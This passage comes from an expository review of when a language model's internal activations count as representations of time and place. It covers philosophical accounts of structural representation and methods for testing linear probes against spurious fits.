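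A strict homomorphism also fails if even one event is misplaced, and every real network misplaces some. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, argue more generally that homomorphism cannot account for misrepresentation. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, instead offer a graded version of isomorphism, which measures the largest share of the system that satisfies the definition exactly once the other items are removed. If 100 shades of red stand for 100 population densities in order, except that the darkest two are swapped, removing one shade and one density restores the order, so the system scores 0.99.

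For a timeline, this would be the largest set of events that are all in the right order. The score needs a baseline, because even a random shuffle of 100 events contains a set of about 16 or 17 in the right order.

### Operations, and how far a network departs from them

A mapping can also preserve an operation, such as adding ten years. Following the algebraic definition that Isaac gives, the condition is

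$$f(x_1 * x_2) = f(x_1) \otimes f(x_2)$$

where $*$ is an operation on the target and $\otimes$ one on the vehicles. They need not be the same operation. Lee and colleagues use the example $e^{x+y} = e^x \times e^y$, in which addition on one side becomes multiplication on the other. A network could do something similar with dates, placing 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930 at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The intervals are unequal, but "add ten years" is always "double".

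The same rule must work from every starting point. In the earlier example, the rule "multiply by 4/3 and add 7/3" adds forty years correctly for two pairs, taking 2 to 5 and 5 to 9. Some rule of this form will fit any two such pairs, so only a third pair could test it. If every item could have its own rule, any operation would be preserved. Maley makes this objection to a loose notion of structural simulation, under which any brain process that turned a pattern for "apple" into an unrelated pattern for "apples" would preserve the structure of plurals.

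An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, turned the condition into a measurement. In simplified notation, their homomorphism error at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{HE}_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{(a,\,b)} \;\big\lVert\, h_\ell(ab) - T_\ell\big(h_\ell(a),\, h_\ell(b)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(a)$ is the model's vector for an expression $a$, and $ab$ is the longer expression made by joining $a$ and $b$. $T_\ell$ is a small function that the researchers train to predict the vector for $ab$ from the vectors for $a$ and $b$. If its error is low, one rule for combining vectors works across many expressions.

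An and Du trained small transformers, with 128-dimensional activations and one to ten layers, on an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" and "walk then look". They tested the models on commands with 5 to 12 actions, longer than any in training, and measured the errors for modifiers ("twice") and connectors ("then") separately. The number of layers made almost no difference. Models that saw only single actions in training had a modifier error of 0.015 to 0.018, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for those that saw at least two, and they were also less accurate on long commands.

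As the number of random nonsense words inserted into the training prompts rose from 0 to 15, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. The modifier error rose from 0.002 to 0.012, while the connector error hardly changed. A curve fitted to the averages at the 16 noise levels explained 73% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$). An and Du then added the modifier error to the training objective to reduce it directly. Accuracy on long commands improved modestly (p = 0.023 over five random seeds), which they take as causal evidence that the structure matters.

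This evidence is weakened because they compute the vector for the whole by averaging the vectors for the parts, rather than taking it from a separate position in the network. For connectors, the operator receives both parts, so an operator that averaged its inputs would have zero error on any network, however disorganised. This may be why the connector error barely moved.

For modifiers, the measured operator receives only the vector for "jump", so the error largely reflects how well that vector predicts the one for "twice". Random words in the prompt could make this prediction harder without affecting how the model combines meanings. During training, the operator receives both vectors, so a perfect score is again possible without any change to the network. The error is also a raw squared distance, so halving every activation would cut it to a quarter.

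The formula is still a good way to test a claim about operations. For dates, one could learn a map for "ten years later" from some pairs of events, apply it to pairs from other decades, and compare its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. The vector for the later event would have to come from the model's own run.

### Why some mapping always exists

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that perception reveals only the structure of the external world. He argued that "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", provided it has the right number of members.

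The proof is short. Take any one-to-one pairing $f$ between sets $A$ and $B$, and any relation $R$ on $A$. Then define a relation on $B$ by

$$S(b_1, b_2) \;\text{ holds exactly when }\; R(f^{-1}(b_1), f^{-1}(b_2)) \;\text{ holds}$$

This makes $f$ an isomorphism by definition. If we can choose $S$ freely, saying that two sets share a structure means only that they are the same size.

Maley shows how this works with a scrambled thermometer, in which 0 °C corresponds to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. The heights go up and then down, so the mapping does not preserve numerical order. But if we invent a relation under which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm comes before 5 cm, the mapping is a homomorphism.

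Linear probes are open to the same objection. Take the ten century features at right angles. For any ten numbers we like, there is a direction $w$ on which the features have exactly those projections. A probe can therefore arrange the centuries in any of 3,628,800 orders, including the chronological one. "Has a smaller projection onto $w$" is then a relation that the analyst built from the labels, just like the invented relation between heights. (There is a causal version of the problem too, in which an analyst reads an algorithm into a system by relabelling its states.)

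### Which relations count

One reply is to admit only natural relations, as the philosopher David Lewis proposed. Maley requires only that the relation be the ordering that magnitudes already have, such as taller or hotter. The scrambled thermometer then fails, because 5 cm is not taller than 44 cm. This works for a thermometer, which has one obvious magnitude. But an activation with 4,096 numbers has a magnitude for every direction in the space, and it is hard to see why one direction should be more natural than another. Maley also grants that homomorphisms between magnitudes are still easy to find. The temperature of a statue in his office probably rises and falls with that of the air, but the statue doesn't represent the air's temperature.

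Isaac prefers to fix the relations in advance. For example, inventing a new order for fractions would not show that fractions and whole numbers have the same order, because the question was about the existing order. He also asks for a mechanism that would produce the mapping, as the optics and wiring of the eye do for the visual cortex.

Testing a probe on held-out data fixes the relation in advance, because the analyst must choose $w$ before seeing the new items. Newman's construction makes no predictions about new items, and Maley's scrambled list can't be used to predict the height for 3 °C. However, if the analyst imposed an order on whole centuries, only a block holdout can test it.

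Fixing the relation in advance stops the analyst from inventing it afterwards, but the network might still not use it. Lee and colleagues describe a thermometer whose maker randomly assigns a height to each temperature and happens to produce the usual scale. Every reading is correct, but they deny that the thermometer is an analog representation, because its rule of interpretation is a list of pairs that doesn't use the relation "taller". For them, the relations that count are the ones in that rule. A thermometer's maker can supply such a rule, but a language model comes with none, and the nearest equivalent is whatever its later layers do with the activation.

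One reply is that representation requires use. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, holds that a homomorphism determines only what something could represent, and that a causal or intentional mechanism determines what it actually represents. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2023), attributes to many philosophers the related view that a mechanism represents because it uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task.

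Plebe and De La Cruz (2018) complain in *Neural Representations Beyond "Plus X"* that such defences all take the form "homomorphism plus X", with X described only in words. The next section discusses C. R. Gallistel's "functioning homomorphism" and Nicholas Shea's "exploitation", which are attempts to say what X is.

For neural networks, this last reply is the most convincing, because researchers can intervene to test whether the network uses the structure. If changes along $w$ alter the model's answers about dates and equal changes along other directions do not, the analyst is unlikely to have invented the relation. But an intervention along $w$ cannot show which grade of structure the network has. A network that kept only the order of events would also respond to it, so the analyst still has to state the relation and test it separately.

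### Are structural and analog representation the same kind?

Maley's main thesis is that structural and analog representation are the same. In 2014, Shea had counted maps as structural representations, but not thermometers. Maley thinks the two differ only in their number of dimensions. In a thermometer, one magnitude varies over time. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level varies across two dimensions of space, and the photograph preserves both the positions of points and the order of their brightness. Map-like brain areas fit the same description.

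Mallory rejects this, although he accepts the point about homomorphism. In his view, vehicles have an analog format when they mirror their contents. Structural representation occurs only when some operation acts on the relations between vehicles, and adding dimensions does not supply that operation. He cites Shea's later work to argue that an analog format is useful even without such an operation, because a small error in the vehicle causes only a small error in the content.

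His example of the missing operation is attention, which computes dot products between vectors at different positions, making their relations available to the rest of the network. Older recurrent networks compress a text into a single state vector and have no step that compares one embedding with another.

Maley would separate representations from the computations that act on them. A simple wind gauge represents wind speed by how fast its head turns, and does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War represented wind speed by the angle of a dial, and thousands of moving parts used that angle to calculate when to release the bombs. Both are analog representations of wind speed, and Maley sees no reason to classify them differently just because one feeds a more complicated machine. He agrees that a homomorphism alone is not enough to establish that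 either is a representation.

Mallory's distinction affects what researchers should test, although part of this disagreement is about labels and Maley says that the terminology matters little. When Gurnee and Tegmark changed a single time neuron in Llama-2, the predicted decade of a song changed, which suggests that later layers read one date from one activation. That could happen in a model that never compares dates. To show structural representation in Mallory's sense, researchers would have to give the model a task such as choosing the older of two films, then move the two activations relative to each other and see whether the answer changes.

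## What turns a correspondence into a representation

Mallory's test, in which changing the relation between two activations should change the answer, has a precedent in the study of animals. In 1990 the psychologist C. R. Gallistel required a representation to have counterparts for the "entities, relations, and operations in the represented system", where operations are processes in the world. Heemskerk and Piccinini quote this wording in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, calls the correspondence a functioning homomorphism if the animal uses it to guide its behaviour.

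His clearest example is dead reckoning, which insects use to find their way home. An animal's position is the sum of all its movements so far. On Gallistel's account, the brain keeps a running total to match:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + d_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the insect's stored displacement from the nest, and $d_t$ is its latest movement, which it estimates from signals about speed and direction. Adding $d_t$ to $r_t$ in the brain corresponds to the insect's movement on the ground, and the insect uses the sum to set a course for home.

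The account predicts specific mistakes. Gallistel notes that the total must not leak, or the brain would represent the animal as getting closer to home while it sat still. If the total shrank by 1% per second, an insect that rested for a minute 100 metres from its nest would be left with a total of $100 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 55$ metres. On its way back, it would stop to look for the nest just over halfway home.

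Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes apply the same standard to quantities in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers*. They count a magnitude in the brain as a number only if the brain does arithmetic with it. They cite an experiment in which chimpanzees saw oranges in two separate places and then picked the numeral for the total. By this standard, a language model does not represent dates just because songs line up by year along a direction in its activations. The model would also have to use the positions along that direction as we use dates, such as by ordering them or subtracting one from another.

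### Place cells and exploitable relations

Gallistel's definition doesn't specify what exploiting a parallel requires. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains this with the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire most when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring spots become linked, so activity in one tends to set off the other. These links correspond to distances on the ground, and in several models of navigation, the rat uses them to plan routes.

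In a simplified version, cells A, B and D form one chain, and A, C, E and D form another. The rat is at A and there is food at D. If activity spreads from A one link at a time, it reaches D after two steps through B and after three through C and E, so the rat sets off towards B. If an experimenter could add a direct link between A and D, each cell would still respond to the same spot as before, but the rat should head straight for D, even with a wall in the way. This intervention changes only a relation between vehicles, so a change in the route would show that the rat's planning depends on that relation.

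Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable if it meets two conditions:

- later processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles
- the relation in the world, and the things it relates, matter to the system's tasks

"Systematically" means that the same relation has the same kind of effect wherever it occurs. If the relation comes in degrees, such as a delay of 1, 2 or 3 milliseconds between two neurons, the effects have to vary with the degree.

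An exploitable correspondence becomes a representation when it helps to explain how the system performs its tasks, and does so directly rather than through another correspondence. The links between the rat's place cells help to explain how it reaches the food from many starting points. Shea then gives the relation its own content, so a link between two cells represents that two places are close together. Heemskerk and Piccinini point out that Gallistel's definition is looser, because it requires the relation between vehicles to mirror a relation in the world but not to have content itself.

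These conditions deal with Newman's problem, which is that some mapping always exists. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and mountains of India, but nobody uses the pebbles to navigate. The Survey of India was an achievement because it represented distances on the ground as distances on paper, which people could easily use.

The conditions also exclude some correspondences that seem much more like representations than the pebbles do. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of food, and similar dances stand for similar directions. Shea nevertheless denies that the system of dances is a structural representation, because a bee that follows a dance uses only the information in that dance to decide where to fly. It never compares two dances, so the relation between them has no effect on its flight.

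The time neuron in Llama-2 resembles the bee dance. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the neuron, but this tested only whether the model uses a single date. By Shea's standard, their experiment is evidence that the model represents when a song came out, but not that it represents a timeline.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, turns Shea's account into two questions for experiments on language models. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing depends on the internal relation. The second, success relevance, is whether the model does better at its task when that relation matches the target more closely.

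An example Williams takes from Shea shows why causal sensitivity matters. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some relation among nearby objects. The shades represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Similarly, a probe might find a direction in activation space even though changing the activations along it would not change the network's output.

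A system can be causally sensitive to a structure without that structure representing what it matches. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match, by chance, the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between patterns, but the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches a fly, so the match with them cannot explain its success. Similarly, if intervening on a structure in a model changes the output, we learn that the structure affects the output but not what it represents.

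Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They gave language models a prompt with one worked example, the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector to the activation, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added this vector during runs on other prompts, where the model would otherwise have named a country. "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu".

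The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others it moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but not to the top. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense. Williams builds on this result to suggest, while acknowledging that he is speculating, that the model might compute the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland. The model would then be sensitive to a relation between vectors.

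The added vector might instead work as an instruction to "give the capital", with later layers looking up each capital separately. It would then work for China and Somalia even if the activations for countries had no consistent relation to those for their capitals. One way to distinguish this from a common offset is to check where the addition moves the activation. If the model relies on a common offset, Poland's activation plus the vector should land near the activation the model produces for Warsaw. If the vector is an instruction, the result could land anywhere that leads later layers to give the right capital.

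Some evidence about relations comes from behaviour alone. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a wrong code but kept the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. It was only 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random, which destroyed the relations.

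A model that had only memorised which code goes with which name should have done badly after the rotation. The tested model succeeded, which suggests that it relied on how the colours relate to each other. The experiment cannot identify the internal states responsible, and it leaves open whether the model's information about those relations is only information about how people use colour words.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's objection

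Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also starts from the philosophy of cognitive science, but her criteria concern information rather than structure. For a pattern of activations to represent a property in a given task, she requires that:

- the activations carry information about the property
- the system uses that information to perform the task
- the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input

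A probe tests the information criterion by measuring the information an activation carries about a property. To test the use criterion, Harding proposes removing that information through an ablation that leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, then checking whether performance drops. The rest of the activation must stay unchanged because damaging it could lower performance whether or not the model uses the property.

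The third criterion is that if correct representations explain why a system succeeds, incorrect ones should explain some of its failures. For example, a model might give the wrong answer about which of two films is older because it represents one film's release date incorrectly.

Yetman keeps the requirement of information and defines it precisely. The mutual information between an internal state $R$ and a feature $z$ is

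$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left once we know $R$. Any value above zero is enough. If events fall evenly into ten centuries, the uncertainty about the century is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. An activation that revealed only whether an event came in the first five centuries or the last five would remove one bit and pass.

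The other conditions are much more demanding. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to $z$, and $R$ must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that the behaviour persists under small changes in circumstances. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the map's owner does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

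Yetman's main objection is that Harding makes representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If a model's timeline counted as a representation only for completing the decade of a song, it would not explain how the model compares the ages of two films. This is a fair objection to a definition, but experiments always test particular tasks. Researchers can address the objection by running the same intervention on several tasks that should all depend on dates, such as completing a decade, choosing the older of two films and stating the gap between them.

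Yetman also rejects the tie between representation and success, and with it the misrepresentation criterion. Someone who holds a map facing the wrong way will reliably get lost by following it. Conversely, a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong.

The reversed map shows a weakness in using accuracy alone to test success relevance. Improving the map might not bring its reader any nearer to their destination, even though every turn they take depends on it. Researchers should therefore also check whether the model's answers change to match the altered structure. If an intervention shifts a film's represented release date 20 years later and the model then ranks the film after those from the intervening years, the model is using that date, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

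### Useful, usable and used

The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often conflate. They are whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system can use, and whether the system actually uses it.

Useful information isn't always usable, meaning easy to decode. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but no simple decoder can extract the object's identity until the visual system has processed them further. Usable information can also be irrelevant to the task, as when a rat's brain carries detail about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat find its way out. Tense was similarly easy to decode from the encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained, but it didn't help with the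 encoders' task.

A successful linear probe shows that information is in a format that a simple decoder could use. This is a reasonable proxy for what a transformer can use, because each layer reads the residual stream through linear maps. But whether information is usable depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which is readable only with the key. A network could similarly contain a decoder for information that a linear probe misses.

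The review sorts studies into three levels by what each study means by "representation". The table applies these levels and the accounts above to a hypothetical case in which a linear probe recovers the date of an event, and the date would help with the model's task, but no later computation depends on it.

| Account | What it asks for | Is the unused date a representation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues, level 1 | information | yes |
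| Baker and colleagues, level 2 | useful information in a usable format | yes |
| Baker and colleagues, level 3 | actual use | no |
| Gallistel | operations on the vehicles that guide behaviour | no |
| Shea | a correspondence that helps explain success at a task | no, though it could become one |
| Williams | causal sensitivity and success relevance | not on these grounds, as it lacks causal sensitivity |
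| Harding | information, use and possible misrepresentation | no, it fails on use |
| Yetman | information, exploitability, behaviour and role | undecided |

Yetman's account does not settle whether the unused date is a representation. The date fails at least the condition on causal role, but Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient without claiming that they are necessary, so this failure does not rule it out.

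Each level suits a different kind of research, so Baker and colleagues don't rank them. An engineer training a new system on an old one's activations needs only usable information. A claim that a model answers questions about dates by using a timeline explains the model's behavior, so it needs evidence that the model does use one. Much of the dispute over Gurnee and Tegmark's title, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, comes from people reading "represent" at different levels.

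Evidence of use can show that a state matters without revealing its format or what it is about. Baker and colleagues mention the neurons that let frogs detect prey. Researchers have known for decades that frogs use these neurons, but still disagree about what the neurons represent.

### Whether the structure adds anything

The philosopher William Ramsey complains that machine learning researchers call any state between a network's input and output a representation, which makes the word nearly meaningless. Requiring that the network use the state only partly answers him, because almost everything inside a trained network affects its output. The effect must also fit what the researcher says the state represents.

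Artiga's definition requires a mechanism to use the structural correspondence itself. A sceptic can reply that the mechanism uses only individual states, each carrying information about its own target, and that the correspondence is a by-product we notice when we compare the states. The bee dance shows that this is sometimes the right description.

Shea's best case against the sceptic is a new place cell that has links to other place cells but does not yet respond to any location. He argues that if the links put it between the cells for two known places, it represents a place between them. On this view, the cell's content comes from its links, since its activity does not yet correlate with that place. Similarly, the distances between an unlabelled dot on a map and the labelled towns determine which place the dot stands for.

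A similar test for a language model could use a town invented in the prompt and described only as lying on the road from Lyon to Geneva. No training text mentions the town, so the model could locate it only through its relations to other places. A probe that put it between the two cities would be weak evidence, since attention could blend information from both names. The evidence would be stronger if the model could work out the town's distance from Turin, and if shifting the activation for Geneva before the model processed the town's name changed that answer accordingly. No result described so far meets this standard for places or dates in a large language model.

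### Matching the world by matching the words

Even a structure that the model uses might not be about the world. Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot represent anything beyond text. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signals to one.

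The argument is strongest if a state can be about something only through causal contact with it. Structural correspondence seems to offer another way, because an octopus, or a model, could build an internal structure that mirrors the world without direct contact. Williams warns that the same problem returns in a new form. A structure $S$ inside the model might match a pattern $T$ in the text, which might match the world $W$. $S$ would then match $W$ as well, even if only its match with $T$ explained what the model does.

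Colour is one of Shea's examples. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that similarities between language models' activations for colour words modestly matched the similarities between the colours. But people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the activations may reflect how the words are used and match the colours only indirectly. Maps raise the same problem, because static word embeddings recover some geography from word use alone. Shea requires the correspondence to explain success directly, and not through some other correspondence, to exclude such indirect matches.

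To decide whether a model represents text or the world, we need to know what counts as success for it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, few people know about the move, and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to state the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word in human writing.

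### Which task the model has

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine its task. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. It keeps this habit because those things have usually been food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed, even though the pellet was small, black and flying. Likewise, a model's task depends on what shaped its behaviour during training.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, 95% of texts still continue with "Warsaw" and 5% with "Kraków". A model that assigned these probabilities would have an average loss of 0.20, while one that gave Kraków 95% and Warsaw 5% would have an average loss of 2.85. Training on this text would penalise a model for favouring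 the correct answer, so Williams concludes that the task of a purely pre-trained model is to produce probable text.

Many models then learn from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Raters may be told to favour honest and helpful answers. They reject some answers for being false, so truth helps shape the model's behaviour in a way it does not in pre-training. Williams argues that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

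The contrast between pre-training and human feedback is less sharp than Williams makes it. Raters who had not heard the news about Kraków would also reward "Warsaw", so the feedback directly tracks their beliefs. Williams could reply that these beliefs are mostly true and that this is why the training works, as with the frog and its flies. But one could defend pre-training in a similar way, since most sentences about capitals are also true. Human feedback does add a person who judges the answer's meaning, but how much that matters depends on how carefully the person checks the facts. Williams would have a stronger case if the reward came from comparing each answer with an up-to-date atlas.

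The relevant training history is the model's own. Gurnee and Tegmark used their lists of names only for the probes, so the lists have no bearing on Llama-2's task. Williams wrongly describes the researchers as having trained their models on a special dataset about places and events.

Harding avoids the question by letting the researcher stipulate the task. This is enough to find out whether a model uses some information to answer questions about capitals, but not whether the information is about cities or about sentences that mention them, because the researcher could stipulate either task.

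Knowing a model's task is not enough to tell what its internal states represent. A model whose only task is to predict text might still use an internal map. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the real locations and then introduce mistakes. Conversely, a model whose task is to give true answers might rely on word associations that are usually correct.

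Williams therefore proposes changing the two correspondences separately. Researchers would adjust the activations at some layer to match the real world more closely, separately adjust them to match the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves performance more. For a pre-trained model, better performance would mean predicting text more accurately, and for a model trained on feedback it would mean giving true answers more often. The test only works where the world and the statistics of text differ. For example, text probably links Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja.

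The comparison would be hard to carry out because the two adjustments need to be equally large, and neither should push activations into regions that later layers do not normally process. The closest experiment Williams finds is by Chen and colleagues, who pushed activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates. Pushing away made their models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing towards helped only slightly. Williams points out that they scored the answers against the facts, although both models were purely pre-trained, and did not try the rival adjustment based on text.

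### Errors about places and errors about names

Mistakes can help distinguish places from place names, because the two kinds of structure make different mistakes likely. Gallistel and colleagues apply this reasoning to rats that had to press a lever a set number of times, from 4 to 24, before looking for food. When the rats erred, their press counts clustered around the right number, with a spread proportional to it, as one would expect if the brain stored a quantity with some noise.

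A digital code would produce a different pattern. In binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000. Misreading a single digit of 15 would give 7, 11, 13, 14 or 31, while 16 would be a rare mistake because every digit differs. Similarly, someone copying out number words is more likely to confuse "seven" with "eleven" than with "eight". Errors are therefore evidence about a representation's format, even when the correct answers look the same.

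If a model represents places, its errors should depend on geographic distance. It should confuse Strasbourg with Kehl, the German town across the Rhine, more often than with Salzburg, whose name looks more similar. It should give "Saigon" and "Ho Chi Minh City" nearly the same position, although the older name appears much more in writing about the Vietnam War. It should place "Birmingham" in England or Alabama, depending on the rest of the text. A structure based on names or their contexts would tend to separate Saigon from Ho Chi Minh City and confuse the two Birminghams.

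Near misses alone are weak evidence, because texts often mention neighbouring places together. A stronger test is whether a single misplacement leads to several matching errors. Prague lies almost on a straight line between Frankfurt and Kraków, about 400 km from each. If a model placed Prague 100 km too far west and calculated distances from the positions it had stored for cities, it should put Prague about 300 km from Frankfurt and 500 km from Kraków. A model that relied on separate associations between pairs of names could make either error without the other. Ernest Davis bet that researchers would not find this kind of pattern in Llama-2.

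Such a test also distinguishes misrepresentation from misuse. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone wearing prism glasses that shift the visual scene. Their visual system still contains good information about where a cup is, but they reach to the wrong place because later processing interprets that information as if the glasses weren't there. If a model's activations have Prague in the wrong place and its answers follow from that position, the model misrepresents where Prague is. If the position is right but the model's answer about distance is still wrong, the error comes from how later layers use the position.

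To tell the two apart, researchers need the position the model uses, which a probe only estimates. They could instead move Prague's activation by a known amount and check whether the distances the model gives to Frankfurt and Kraków change in opposite directions. Less famous towns would work even better, because a model may have memorised the distance between two major cities from its training text rather than compute it.

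## Ruling out structure supplied by the probe or the analyst

Moving Prague's activation by a known amount is informative only if the activations contain positions. The analyst therefore has to find out first how much of the map came from fitting the probe.

### Fitting 26 letters to any shape

Take one activation for each letter of the alphabet from a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, it is almost certain that no letter's activation is a weighted sum of the others. Now draw any 26 points on a page, put their coordinates in $Y$, and set

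$$W = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} Y$$

The probe's predictions are $AW = AA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}Y = Y$, so every letter lands exactly on its target. The $R^2$ on these letters would be 1 whether the targets lay along a line, around a circle or on any other shape. A linear map can send $n$ points in general position to any targets if the space they lie in has at least $n$ dimensions. This condition is easily met here, because each target coordinate gives only 26 equations for 4,096 weights.

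Testing the probe on letters held out from fitting reveals that the teapot shape came from the analyst. If the analyst assigned letters to points on the outline at random, a probe fitted to 21 of them has no basis for placing the other five. If the targets were instead positions in the alphabet and the probe placed the five correctly, the activations would probably contain something related to alphabetical order.

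Five letters are weak evidence, though, because random guesses put them in the right order once in 120 tries. If the layers gave independent results, an analyst who tried all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B would have a 23% chance of finding at least one perfect order by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but it rises with every extra prompt, penalty or shape the analyst tries.

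More data can hide the problem. Suppose the analyst records each letter in 100 sentences and splits the 2,600 activations at random into training and test halves. Every letter then appears in both halves. A probe that memorised the teapot can also place the test activations correctly, as long as each letter's activations stay close together across sentences. The low error would show only that the probe can recognise letters. To prevent this, the analyst has to hold out whole letters, as Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries.

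### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this kind of memorising. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using a corpus with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so that every "cat" might count as a verb. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as

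$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one can also learn arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

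This control is still standard. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it. However, the control score depends on more than the probe, so the survey goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task by returning the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of those, the table is right about 96% of the time. The control therefore measures how easily a probe can recover a word's identity, and this ease depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control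 task fell substantially when the trained model's weights were replaced with random ones.

This complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest it was more selective because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank layers or models, though it works well for choosing between probes on the same activations.

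Maps need a different control. If each place appears once and gets random coordinates, no probe can predict the coordinates of a new place, so the control score is about zero and selectivity equals the ordinary score. A better control would move whole countries to random positions on the globe and keep the layout inside each one. A probe should do about as well on this scrambled world as on the real one if the model has only country features, and worse if the model has coordinates. It should have some success on the scrambled world in either case, because a probe using 4,096 dimensions can fit arbitrary positions for about 200 countries, much as it can for the 26 letters.

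### Description length

A probe that memorises usually needs more examples than one that finds a simple rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) builds this difference into the probe's score. In the paper's setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and almost none when $p$ is close to 1.

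Bob also needs the probe. In the version called the online code, Alice avoids sending it because both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and the receiver then train a probe $\theta_1$ on these labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until block $S$. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. If the probe predicts the labels well after a few examples, the total code length $L$ is short.

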